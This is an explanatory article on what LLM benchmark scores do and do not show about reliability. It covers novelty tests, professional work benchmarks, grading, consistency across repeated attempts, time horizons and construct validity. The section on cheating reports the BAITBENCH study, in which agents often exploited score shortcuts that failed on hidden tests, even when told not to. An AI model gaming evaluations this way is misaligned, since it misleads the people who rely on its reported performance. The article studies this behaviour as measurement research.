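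Stronger reasoning models have had trouble when they must infer part of the situation. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests whether models can work out what a program would have done under different conditions when one of its variables is hidden. The model must infer the hidden value from what the program did, then use it to calculate the new result. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the coding problems when given the value, but got fewer than half right when they had to infer it.

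Open-ended questions of this kind are still difficult for more recent models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to trace the long-term consequences of an imagined change to the world. GPT-5.5 scored highest and Claude Opus 4.7 second, but no model came close to a perfect score. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable laws determine more of what follows. These answers are much harder to check than sums, because a scorer has to judge whether the chain of causes is coherent and covers enough of the consequences.

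### Unfamiliar programming languages

The largest recent gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problems is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. These include Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, in which programs are written as dialogue in a play.

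Each prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, and with or without them the models solved problems only from the easiest of four levels. In base-9 addition, by contrast, examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy.

But the fall reflects the difficulty of these languages as well as their unfamiliarity. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and even an expert would take far longer to write a sorting program in Brainfuck than in Python. A program ran every answer on six test cases and gave credit only if all six passed, so the scores are objective but don't show partial progress.

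Models can do better with tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six coding agents problems from the same benchmark and let them edit files and run programs. The strongest agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, then debugged the Python. When the researchers banned this method, scores fell sharply.

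These agents handled a new task by turning it into a familiar one. This kind of transfer is valuable, but it requires a way to translate the new task into the familiar one and a way to test the result. Written advice based on the method did little to improve weaker agents. Python helper code from Opus, which contained no solutions, greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still did badly.

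### New wording

Rewording a question is a much smaller change, since the correct answer stays the same. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and had GPT-4o mini rephrase each one five times. They then tested 34 models on the new versions. Scores fell significantly, but the models ranked in roughly the same order as before.

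The models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24%, which is about chance, to 87%. With differences that large, a fall of several points would leave most of the ranking unchanged. The stable order is therefore a less reliable guide for choosing between two models with similar scores.

Some of the fall may also come from the rephrasing. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose how an unfinished passage continues, but GPT-4o mini was told to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way when it rephrased the questions. A completed fragment may no longer lead to the correct option. Lunardi and colleagues did check samples of the paraphrases for meaning, and the problem would have been smaller on benchmarks made up of full questions.

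### New subject matter and new combinations

Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, tested several kinds of novelty on one task. The model has to find the words in a text that refer to times or events. In a sentence about a company announcing a merger on Monday, these are "Monday" and "announced". The team started with sentences from news articles and then changed them in five ways:

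- They altered the wording or spelling but kept the meaning.
- They replaced names and specialist terms with other words.
- They used clinical notes instead of news.
- They gave the model whole documents instead of sentences.
- They asked for times and events together instead of separately.

They tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven styles of prompt, for 42 combinations. When one combination did better than another on the news sentences, it usually also did better on the changed versions, except on clinical notes. For events, the rankings on clinical notes ran opposite to those on most other versions, and the models missed 67% to 80% of the events that human annotators had marked.

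Clinical notes are hard to read because they are full of abbreviations and clipped sentences. Different teams also annotated the notes and the news articles, and they may have defined an event differently. If so, the task itself changed, and the prompts didn't explain the change. Prompts with examples from the news would have illustrated the news team's definition, but these examples improved results even on the clinical notes, so they can't be the main cause of the failures.

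The team also compared Mistral models with 3, 24 and 123 billion parameters. The larger ones handled altered wording and long documents better, but they were not significantly better on new subject matter or on the combined task. The comparison covers only one model family and one narrow skill, and the models were not the strongest of 2026, but it is direct evidence that scale can help with some kinds of novelty and not others.

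### Games built to be new

All the tests above start from something that models already do well. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games that its designers invented. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to find out by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on later, harder levels.

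The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared the programs needed to solve them. They considered the games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of the two separate solutions. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could get past the introductory level by luck.

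The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so a system that eventually wins by trying everything scores badly. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that the player won 70% of the games.

In March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

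This is some of the strongest evidence that models can deal with new rules. The official games are private, so a model can't have memorised their solutions. The game itself determines whether a player has won, and the score is an average over all the private games, so failures count. A system probably couldn't match human efficiency without working out at least some of the rules as it played.

But keeping games private prevents contamination more reliably than it prevents training on the test task. The ARC Prize Foundation believes such training happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and then train it on the solutions that a program confirms are correct. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the puzzles' colours, although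 the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the benchmark.

Developers could have made practice games for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way between March and November. A model trained on them would still have to learn each private game, but it would already be trained to test every key, look for a goal and treat later levels as building on earlier ones. Researchers could measure this effect by adapting the correction for training on the test task: give every model the same practice games, then check how much of the difference between older and newer models remains.

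GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also differ by 30 points. The 100% therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and someone who uses the model in another way can't assume the same performance.

### Unpublished and unsolved problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is another source of problems whose answers are not in the training data. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not published. Because the set is fixed, anyone can count how many problems a system fails to solve. Checking answers is harder than in a game, because an expert has to read each proof and a wrong one can look convincing.

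If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have memorised its solution at all. AI systems solved several famous problems of this kind in 2026:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).
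- By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that it is very quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.
- In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).
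- In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

These results show that AI systems can go well beyond repeating known answers, but it is less clear how new the methods were. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whoever is right, a problem can be unsolved even though most of the ideas needed to solve it already exist. Solving it may then require combining known skills in a new way, which is a real and difficult form of transfer.

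The rules of the task, however, were familiar. A proof of a famous conjecture must follow the same logic as textbook proofs, and models have trained on many of those. Base-9 addition, by contrast, combined an easy sum with an unfamiliar rule. A system can therefore solve a problem that experts couldn't solve for decades and still make mistakes on a simple task whose rules differ from those it was trained on.

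The ARC Prize Foundation similarly argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and if something can check their answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. The foundation wrote this in the spring of 2026, before the large rise in scores on its own games. Those games are a partial counterexample, because they give the player exact feedback but depend on very little knowledge of any field.

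The list of solved problems also leaves out the ones the same systems tried and failed to solve, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. Even a very low success rate can be enough with a proof checker, which can pick out a single correct proof from thousands of attempts. But someone who asks a model for legal advice has no such checker and usually reads only the first answer.

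## Open-ended tasks and success on every attempt

A multiple-choice question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, and its options include the right answer and show what kind of answer the examiner wants. A model gets much less of this help on a generative task, in which it has to produce a document, a program or another piece of work.

The same model can get very different scores on the two kinds of task. Surge AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond but 30.7% on GDP.pdf, a test Surge built from professional documents such as loan agreements and wiring schematics. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has the best result, 33.4%, in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, which gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. GPQA Diamond and GDP.pdf also differ in subject and scoring, so the format can't account for the whole gap.

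### What producing an answer involves

In an open-ended task, the model first has to find the relevant information. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* introduced a test of office work with nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. For each task requirement, the company worked out the smallest set of files a model had to read to meet it. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the requirements that depended only on the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

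On an open-ended task, an AI agent also has to decide what the person wants and how to do it. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on professional projects. About three-quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often wrote a makeshift script where a professional would have used specialist software. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out the steps.

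A piece of work usually has to satisfy many requirements. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all of them in only 36% of attempts (0.95^20). Exact-match scoring penalises long answers for the same reason. To meet all 20 requirements in 90% of attempts, the model would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Failures to meet real requirements tend to occur together, so the true figure is somewhat better than this. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on everyday errands, and they met individual safety requirements 94% of the time. Tasks with such requirements typically had about four each. If failures were independent, around 23% of the runs on those tasks would have failed at least one requirement, but only about 17% did.

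Finally, the model has to notice its own mistakes, because there is no list of options to check its answer against. In AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 looked at an image of its work about 21 times per task before handing it in, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in ten tasks. Artificial Analysis found that models that looked more often produced better-presented documents. This is only a correlation, and a model can look at a spreadsheet many times without noticing a wrong total.

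### Tests of realistic work in 2026

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks, and the official tasks are private. Claude Fable 5 did best in June, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Much of the remaining work was partly right, but on 31 tasks no model met more than half of the requirements.

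That 3% may be out of date. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, ranks models by Elo ratings, which are based on comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, leads with 1,811 points, and Fable 5.2, released in November, has 1,781. These ratings measure how well a model does relative to the others, but not how often it gets everything right.

*Agents' Last Exam*, led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers 55 fields of work done on computers. More than 250 professionals contributed, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. In the June paper, the best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported 26.2% for the same system, apparently from another version of the paper.

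Scores have since risen a lot. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. The public set shrank from 152 tasks to 122 between the two versions, so the change of tasks may explain some of the rise. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% with partial credit, so it completed much of the work on many of the tasks it failed.

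SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published the GDPx benchmark on 2 November. The benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, trading, law and biology, and gives a model up to eight hours per task. According to Under30CEO, one finance task starts partway through a simulated acquisition, with about 2,000 files to search. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (10.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (9.6%).

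The 12% is an average over three attempts, with each field counting equally, though news reports often describe it as the share of tasks completed. *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, from menow.fr, explains that some fields use pass-or-fail scoring and others a continuous score. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* adds that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Some low scores reflect refusals more than inability. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra would have come first without the three fields where the filters intervened.

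ShellBench's tasks are the closest to what ordinary users ask for. Koc and colleagues grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by topic and had developers build 100 tasks from the common groups, such as arranging an appointment or checking a bill. A typical task comes with 188 files, some of them out of date. The team tested 12 models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions), except for one model that ran in only four. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort in every harness it ran in, for a total of 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%.

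| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | 91 office tasks | Meeting every requirement | 3% |
| Agents' Last Exam, June 2026 | 152 professional projects | Full credit | 24.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 professional projects | Full credit | 45.9% |
| GDPx, November 2026 | Long assignments in 11 fields | Pass or fail in some fields, continuous score in others | 12% |
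| ShellBench, November 2026 | 100 everyday errands | Meeting every requirement | 62.5% |

The scoring rule strongly affects these numbers. In one ShellBench task, the assistant had to find a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. Models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. Another 331 failed only because they did not name all the required files, and they got the same grade as an attempt that chose a closed restaurant. A user might not mind the missing file names unless they wanted to check the answer.

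The choice of tasks also affects the scores. For *Agents' Last Exam*, the organisers wanted projects that take an expert substantial time. They also describe their hardest tier as the one where most agents score zero, so the best result there (2.6%, or one task in 38) partly reflects how they sorted the tasks. ShellBench started from common requests, but its reviewers also considered difficulty, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Scores would probably be higher on tasks drawn at random from a normal working week.

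### Grading open-ended work

People disagree about the quality of open-ended work. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compared a model's work with a professional's on tasks that take seven hours on average, judging structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. Under30CEO reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time if they had chosen at random.

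Where they could, Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by having programs check the results. For a machine-tool task, for example, a program can check that the tool won't collide with anything and then measure the accuracy of the finished surface. They sent back any task that could be scored only by asking a model whether the result looked right. This makes the scores more objective, but it excludes the most open-ended work. By their rules, "design an RPG game with monsters" is unsuitable, while reproducing an existing game is acceptable because a program can compare the copy with the original.

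ShellBench uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as the judge for 90 of its 100 tasks. Human annotators checked a sample of its decisions on single requirements and agreed with 89.9% of them. But in all-or-nothing scoring, a judge's mistakes accumulate just as a model's do. The annotators rejected 12 of the judge's 198 passes, or about 6%. If such mistakes were independent, then when the judge passed all eight requirements of a task, there would be about a 39% chance that people would fail at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because work that meets one requirement is more likely to meet the others. The annotators also overturned 16 of the judge's 80 fails.

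Nobody checked the grades for whole tasks against human judgement. When Koc and colleagues had the judge repeatedly grade 40 unchanged pieces of work, six received both a pass and a fail. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models being tested and scored only 1.1 percentage points below the top model, so even a slight bias for or against its own work could change the order of the top three. Such a bias couldn't plausibly explain why GPT-6 Luna scored 18.8% and the leaders more than 60%.

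A rubric can also miss errors that its writer did not foresee. Artificial Analysis describes a legal benchmark that now gives no credit for work containing a material made-up claim, even if the work passes every item on the rubric. A lawyer would care about such a claim even if the rubric did not list it.

### Consistency over repeated attempts

Reliability includes how consistently a model succeeds at the same task. If its chance of success on task i is p_i, its ordinary score, Pass@1, is the average of p_i over all tasks. Pass^k, its chance of succeeding k times in a row, is the average of p_i^k.

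Two models with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One might have an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | 80% chance on every task | Always solves the same 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds on all eight attempts | 17% | 80% |
| Succeeds at least once in eight attempts | More than 99.99% | 80% |

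The second model is better for someone who has to rely on a single attempt, because it fails on the same tasks every time and they can learn which ones to avoid giving it. Someone who can recognise a correct answer and try again is better off with the first model, which fails at random and may succeed on another attempt.

Real models fall in between. GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5% on ShellBench. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have passed all three attempts 24% of the time and at least one 95% of the time. It actually passed all three on 48.8% of tasks and at least one on 75.1%. It failed every attempt on about a quarter of tasks and had mixed results on another 26.3%. These figures imply that after one success, another attempt at the same task would succeed about 86% of the time. That is much higher than 62.5%, but still too low for someone who wants to set up a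 task once and stop checking it.

Not every work benchmark measures whether an agent succeeds on every attempt. In *APEX–Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks from banking, consulting and law, and the best one succeeded 24.0% of the time on one attempt. According to Koc and colleagues, that benchmark also reports how often agents succeed on all eight of eight attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that AA-Briefcase runs each task only once, so its scores don't measure consistency.

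A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same statistical task 20 times. It had to write a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 data sets, using the instructions given to teams of statisticians in a 2016 competition. Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranked entries in the competition. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 counts as large.

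The task was the same every time, so differences in difficulty can't explain this spread. But with three failures in only 20 attempts, the true rate of programs that don't run could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The comparison with people is also uneven, because each human team chose which programs to submit, and nobody asked one statistician to start from scratch 20 times. Codex 5.2 is considerably older than the leading models of late 2026.

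### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation organisation whose researcher underestimated progress in early 2026, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Skilled people are timed on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and models then attempt the same ones. The team fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

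P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. The formula gives 50% when t equals h, so a model with a time horizon of one hour is expected to fail half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

In March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 59 minutes. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only about 15 minutes. These two points determine the curve, which gives a horizon of roughly 3 minutes at 95% success and less than a minute at 99%. The last two figures are rough because a few faulty tasks or grading errors would distort the top of the curve.

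METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons were still the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about 7 hours at 80%. That ratio depends on the steepness of the curve, which could have changed.

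Even the lower figure can be consistent with the results on ShellBench, where the best model fails more than a third of everyday errands. A time horizon relates success to task length on one collection of tasks, and length is only one source of difficulty. A programming problem can take a person days and still have a clear goal and tests that the model can run. Choosing a restaurant is quick, but the model has to notice that one email overrules an old listing, and it gets no signal if it misses the email. The benchmarks also have different pass marks, so their percentages are not comparable.

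### Mistakes on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that giving language models only easy tasks was not a safe way to avoid errors at the time. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*, they tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information, and compared the results with how hard people expected each question to be.

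Models did worse on questions that people considered harder. But even the larger and more heavily tuned models had no range of easy questions that they reliably answered without mistakes. They got more answers right than earlier models, but they also often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that an earlier model would have avoided. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. "Less reliable" in the title therefore refers to the pattern of errors, not to a fall in overall accuracy.

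All those models are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from Google DeepMind, is used to check current models for the same weakness, though it does not repeat the experiment. It has 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

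The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total, the average success rate for these five fell to 85.8%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would meet this standard only 61% of the time, so the errors were concentrated in certain families, much as in ShellBench. All five models solved every question at least once, so they did not simply lack the ability.

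The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and then built a family around it. Most simple questions would have been excluded because all the models always get them right, so these results don't give the error rate on easy questions in general. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved understanding images, and more reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Current models are therefore far more dependable on easy written questions than the models Zhou's team tested, although a user still can't assume they will get a question right just because it looks easy.

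### Checking, retries and tools

An unreliable model can still be useful if something else catches its mistakes, as the proof checker Lean does in mathematics. The success rate of a single attempt then affects how many attempts the model needs, but not whether the accepted result is correct.

Most checkers are less strict than Lean. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p, and a checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, and each attempt is independent, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

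p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a model is right 60% of the time, 93% of the accepted answers will be right. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the figure is only 50%, and for one that is right once in 1,000 attempts, it is less than 1%. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong answers, so even the weakest of these models would end up with a correct proof. This is a large part of why AI systems can solve famous problems in mathematics and still fail at office work.

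The formula is too optimistic when a model checks its own work, because the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer can also lead the model to accept it. More thinking time has also helped the best models only to a limited extent. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest added 2.9 to 4.2 percentage points to the ShellBench scores of the top three, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1. Agents in these work tests already had tools and could reopen their files before finishing, so their scores include at least some of the benefit of self-checking.

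An outside check can catch some errors easily. Three of the programs that Codex 5.2 wrote crashed, which a test run on a little invented data would have revealed, and anyone would notice an estimate that was off by billions. Another of its programs was typically off by about three standard deviations, which would be harder to spot. To check a restaurant recommendation, the user has to open the files it relies on, which is a good reason for ShellBench to require the model to name them.

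Retrying also makes sense only when a failed attempt does no harm, which is true of a draft or a proof but not of a payment or an email. In one ShellBench task, 40% of the attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment to a freight company. Of all the attempts that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement, such as by disclosing a private calendar entry in a reply. A person who approves each payment and email can catch these mistakes before they do harm, but only if that person knows which ones are correct. For a finance task with 2,000 files, checking this could take nearly as long as doing the work.

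## Why a benchmark score does not establish reliability on untested tasks

People often treat a model's high benchmark score as a sign that it will do well at their own work, even if no benchmark covers that work. This inference has four premises:

1. The score is a good estimate of how often the model succeeds at the benchmark's own kind of task.
2. Those tasks represent a broader ability, such as mathematical reasoning.
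3. That ability explains whether the model will succeed at the new task.
4. People will use the model under the same conditions as in the test.

One premise can fail while the others hold. A model could understand tax law well, and have a benchmark score that accurately reflects this, but still give a client bad advice because the client forgot to mention a date.

### What a score estimates

Suppose a model handles 300 test cases without failing. If its true failure rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^300. This chance drops to 5% when f is about 1%, so the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, n cases without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases would therefore take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

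The limit applies only to the population from which the testers drew their cases at random. If all 300 cases were contracts under New York law, the result puts no limit on the failure rate for leases from Quebec. The cases must also be independent. If they consisted of 75 groups of four close variants, and the model always got all four right or all four wrong, there would be only 75 independent cases and the limit would rise to about 4%.

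Even a perfect score can therefore be weak evidence about other tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts at four accounting tasks. Barton works for Mercor, which sells AI evaluations and training data. Twenty flawless attempts limit the failure rate on those four tasks to about 14%. But because there were only four tasks, the failure rate on accounting tasks in general could still be up to 53%, even if Mercor had picked the four at random. Mercor also simplified the tasks for the study. The comparison with people is more convincing, because the 12 junior accountants who did the same work averaged only about 37%.

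A score also depends on the benchmark's mix of common and rare cases. A model that gets 95% of common cases right and 50% of rare ones would score 90.5% on a benchmark where one case in ten is rare (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%). In a workplace where four in ten are rare, the same model would get 77% right.

A user who knew both accuracies could recalculate the average for their own workplace. But a 300-question test in which a tenth of the cases are rare has only 30 rare cases. If the model got half of those right, its true accuracy on rare cases could plausibly be between 32% and 68%, and the forecast for the workplace would range from about 70% to 84%. The user also couldn't include any kind of case that the test left out, because they would have no accuracy for it.

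A user also cannot tell from a model's average score which cases it will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a maths competition. Someone relying on that figure alone would predict the same chance of success on an easy AIME problem as on a very hard one.

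Comparisons between models have a margin of error too. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the two best agents at banking, law and consulting tasks scored 75.5% and 73.5%, each with a margin of nearly five points. A buyer has little reason to prefer one to the other based on these scores alone.

### Whether the tasks represent an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A reading test has low construct validity if people can answer the questions without reading the passage. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. One part of it, predictive validity, is how well scores predict later performance. This part matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a new task.

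*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully researchers check their benchmarks. It reviews 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark, found among 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about the papers. The table gives some of the results.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
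|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Many benchmark designers used whatever questions were easy to obtain, a practice called convenience sampling. About 12% of the papers relied on it entirely and another 27% used it in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of AIME, a maths exam that students take without a calculator. Its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

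A task may also require skills other than the one the benchmark is supposed to measure. GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logical reasoning, and a model that lacks any of these can fail. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths but are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. They recommend testing the extra skills separately, sampling tasks at random, keeping some questions private and studying models' errors.

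These percentages describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be good even if its paper includes no statistical test. The 53.4% may be too high, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. On 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, as well as everything from 2025 and 2026.

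### Scores that come from cheating

An agent can also raise its score by cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, researchers gave seven agents prediction problems with an optional shortcut. In one problem, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could write a program that looked up each one's usual value instead of predicting it from the other data. The lookup raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test with new people or devices.

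The agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs, and the rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling them not to take shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. One problem had random labels, so no agent could honestly do better than 50%. On that problem, runs that cheated typically scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one, while the difference for other runs was about half a point.

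Those rates come from problems designed to elicit cheating and from models that are no longer the newest, so they don't show how often current agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks. A hidden test on fresh data can reveal whether a high public score came from this kind of shortcut.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Even a valid measure of an ability helps only if that ability determines success on the new task. Researchers can check this by measuring a model's abilities on some tasks and using those measurements to predict its results on others. Kearns did so with a latent factor model, but needed other models' scores on the task being predicted. Zhou and colleagues don't need those scores because they rate the task itself.

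Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, following written guidelines with examples for each level.
2. The model under study answers thousands of these questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers find the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. This level is the model's ability on that scale.
4. They rate a new question in the same way and compare its demands with the model's abilities.

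Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another, atypicality, roughly measures novelty by rating how unlikely the question is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests. The last, volume, reflects how long a competent person would need. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

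In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model with an ability of 2 for understanding other minds would probably fail it, however good it was at maths.

To measure each ability, the researchers use only questions that don't demand any other ability at a higher level. Otherwise, a model might fail a science question because of the maths in it, and the failure would count against its knowledge of science. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for natural science, so it should answer more than half of level 4 questions correctly and fewer than half of level 5 questions. Unlike a general factor, this score doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. Adding easy questions would raise the model's average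 score but should leave its ability score roughly unchanged.

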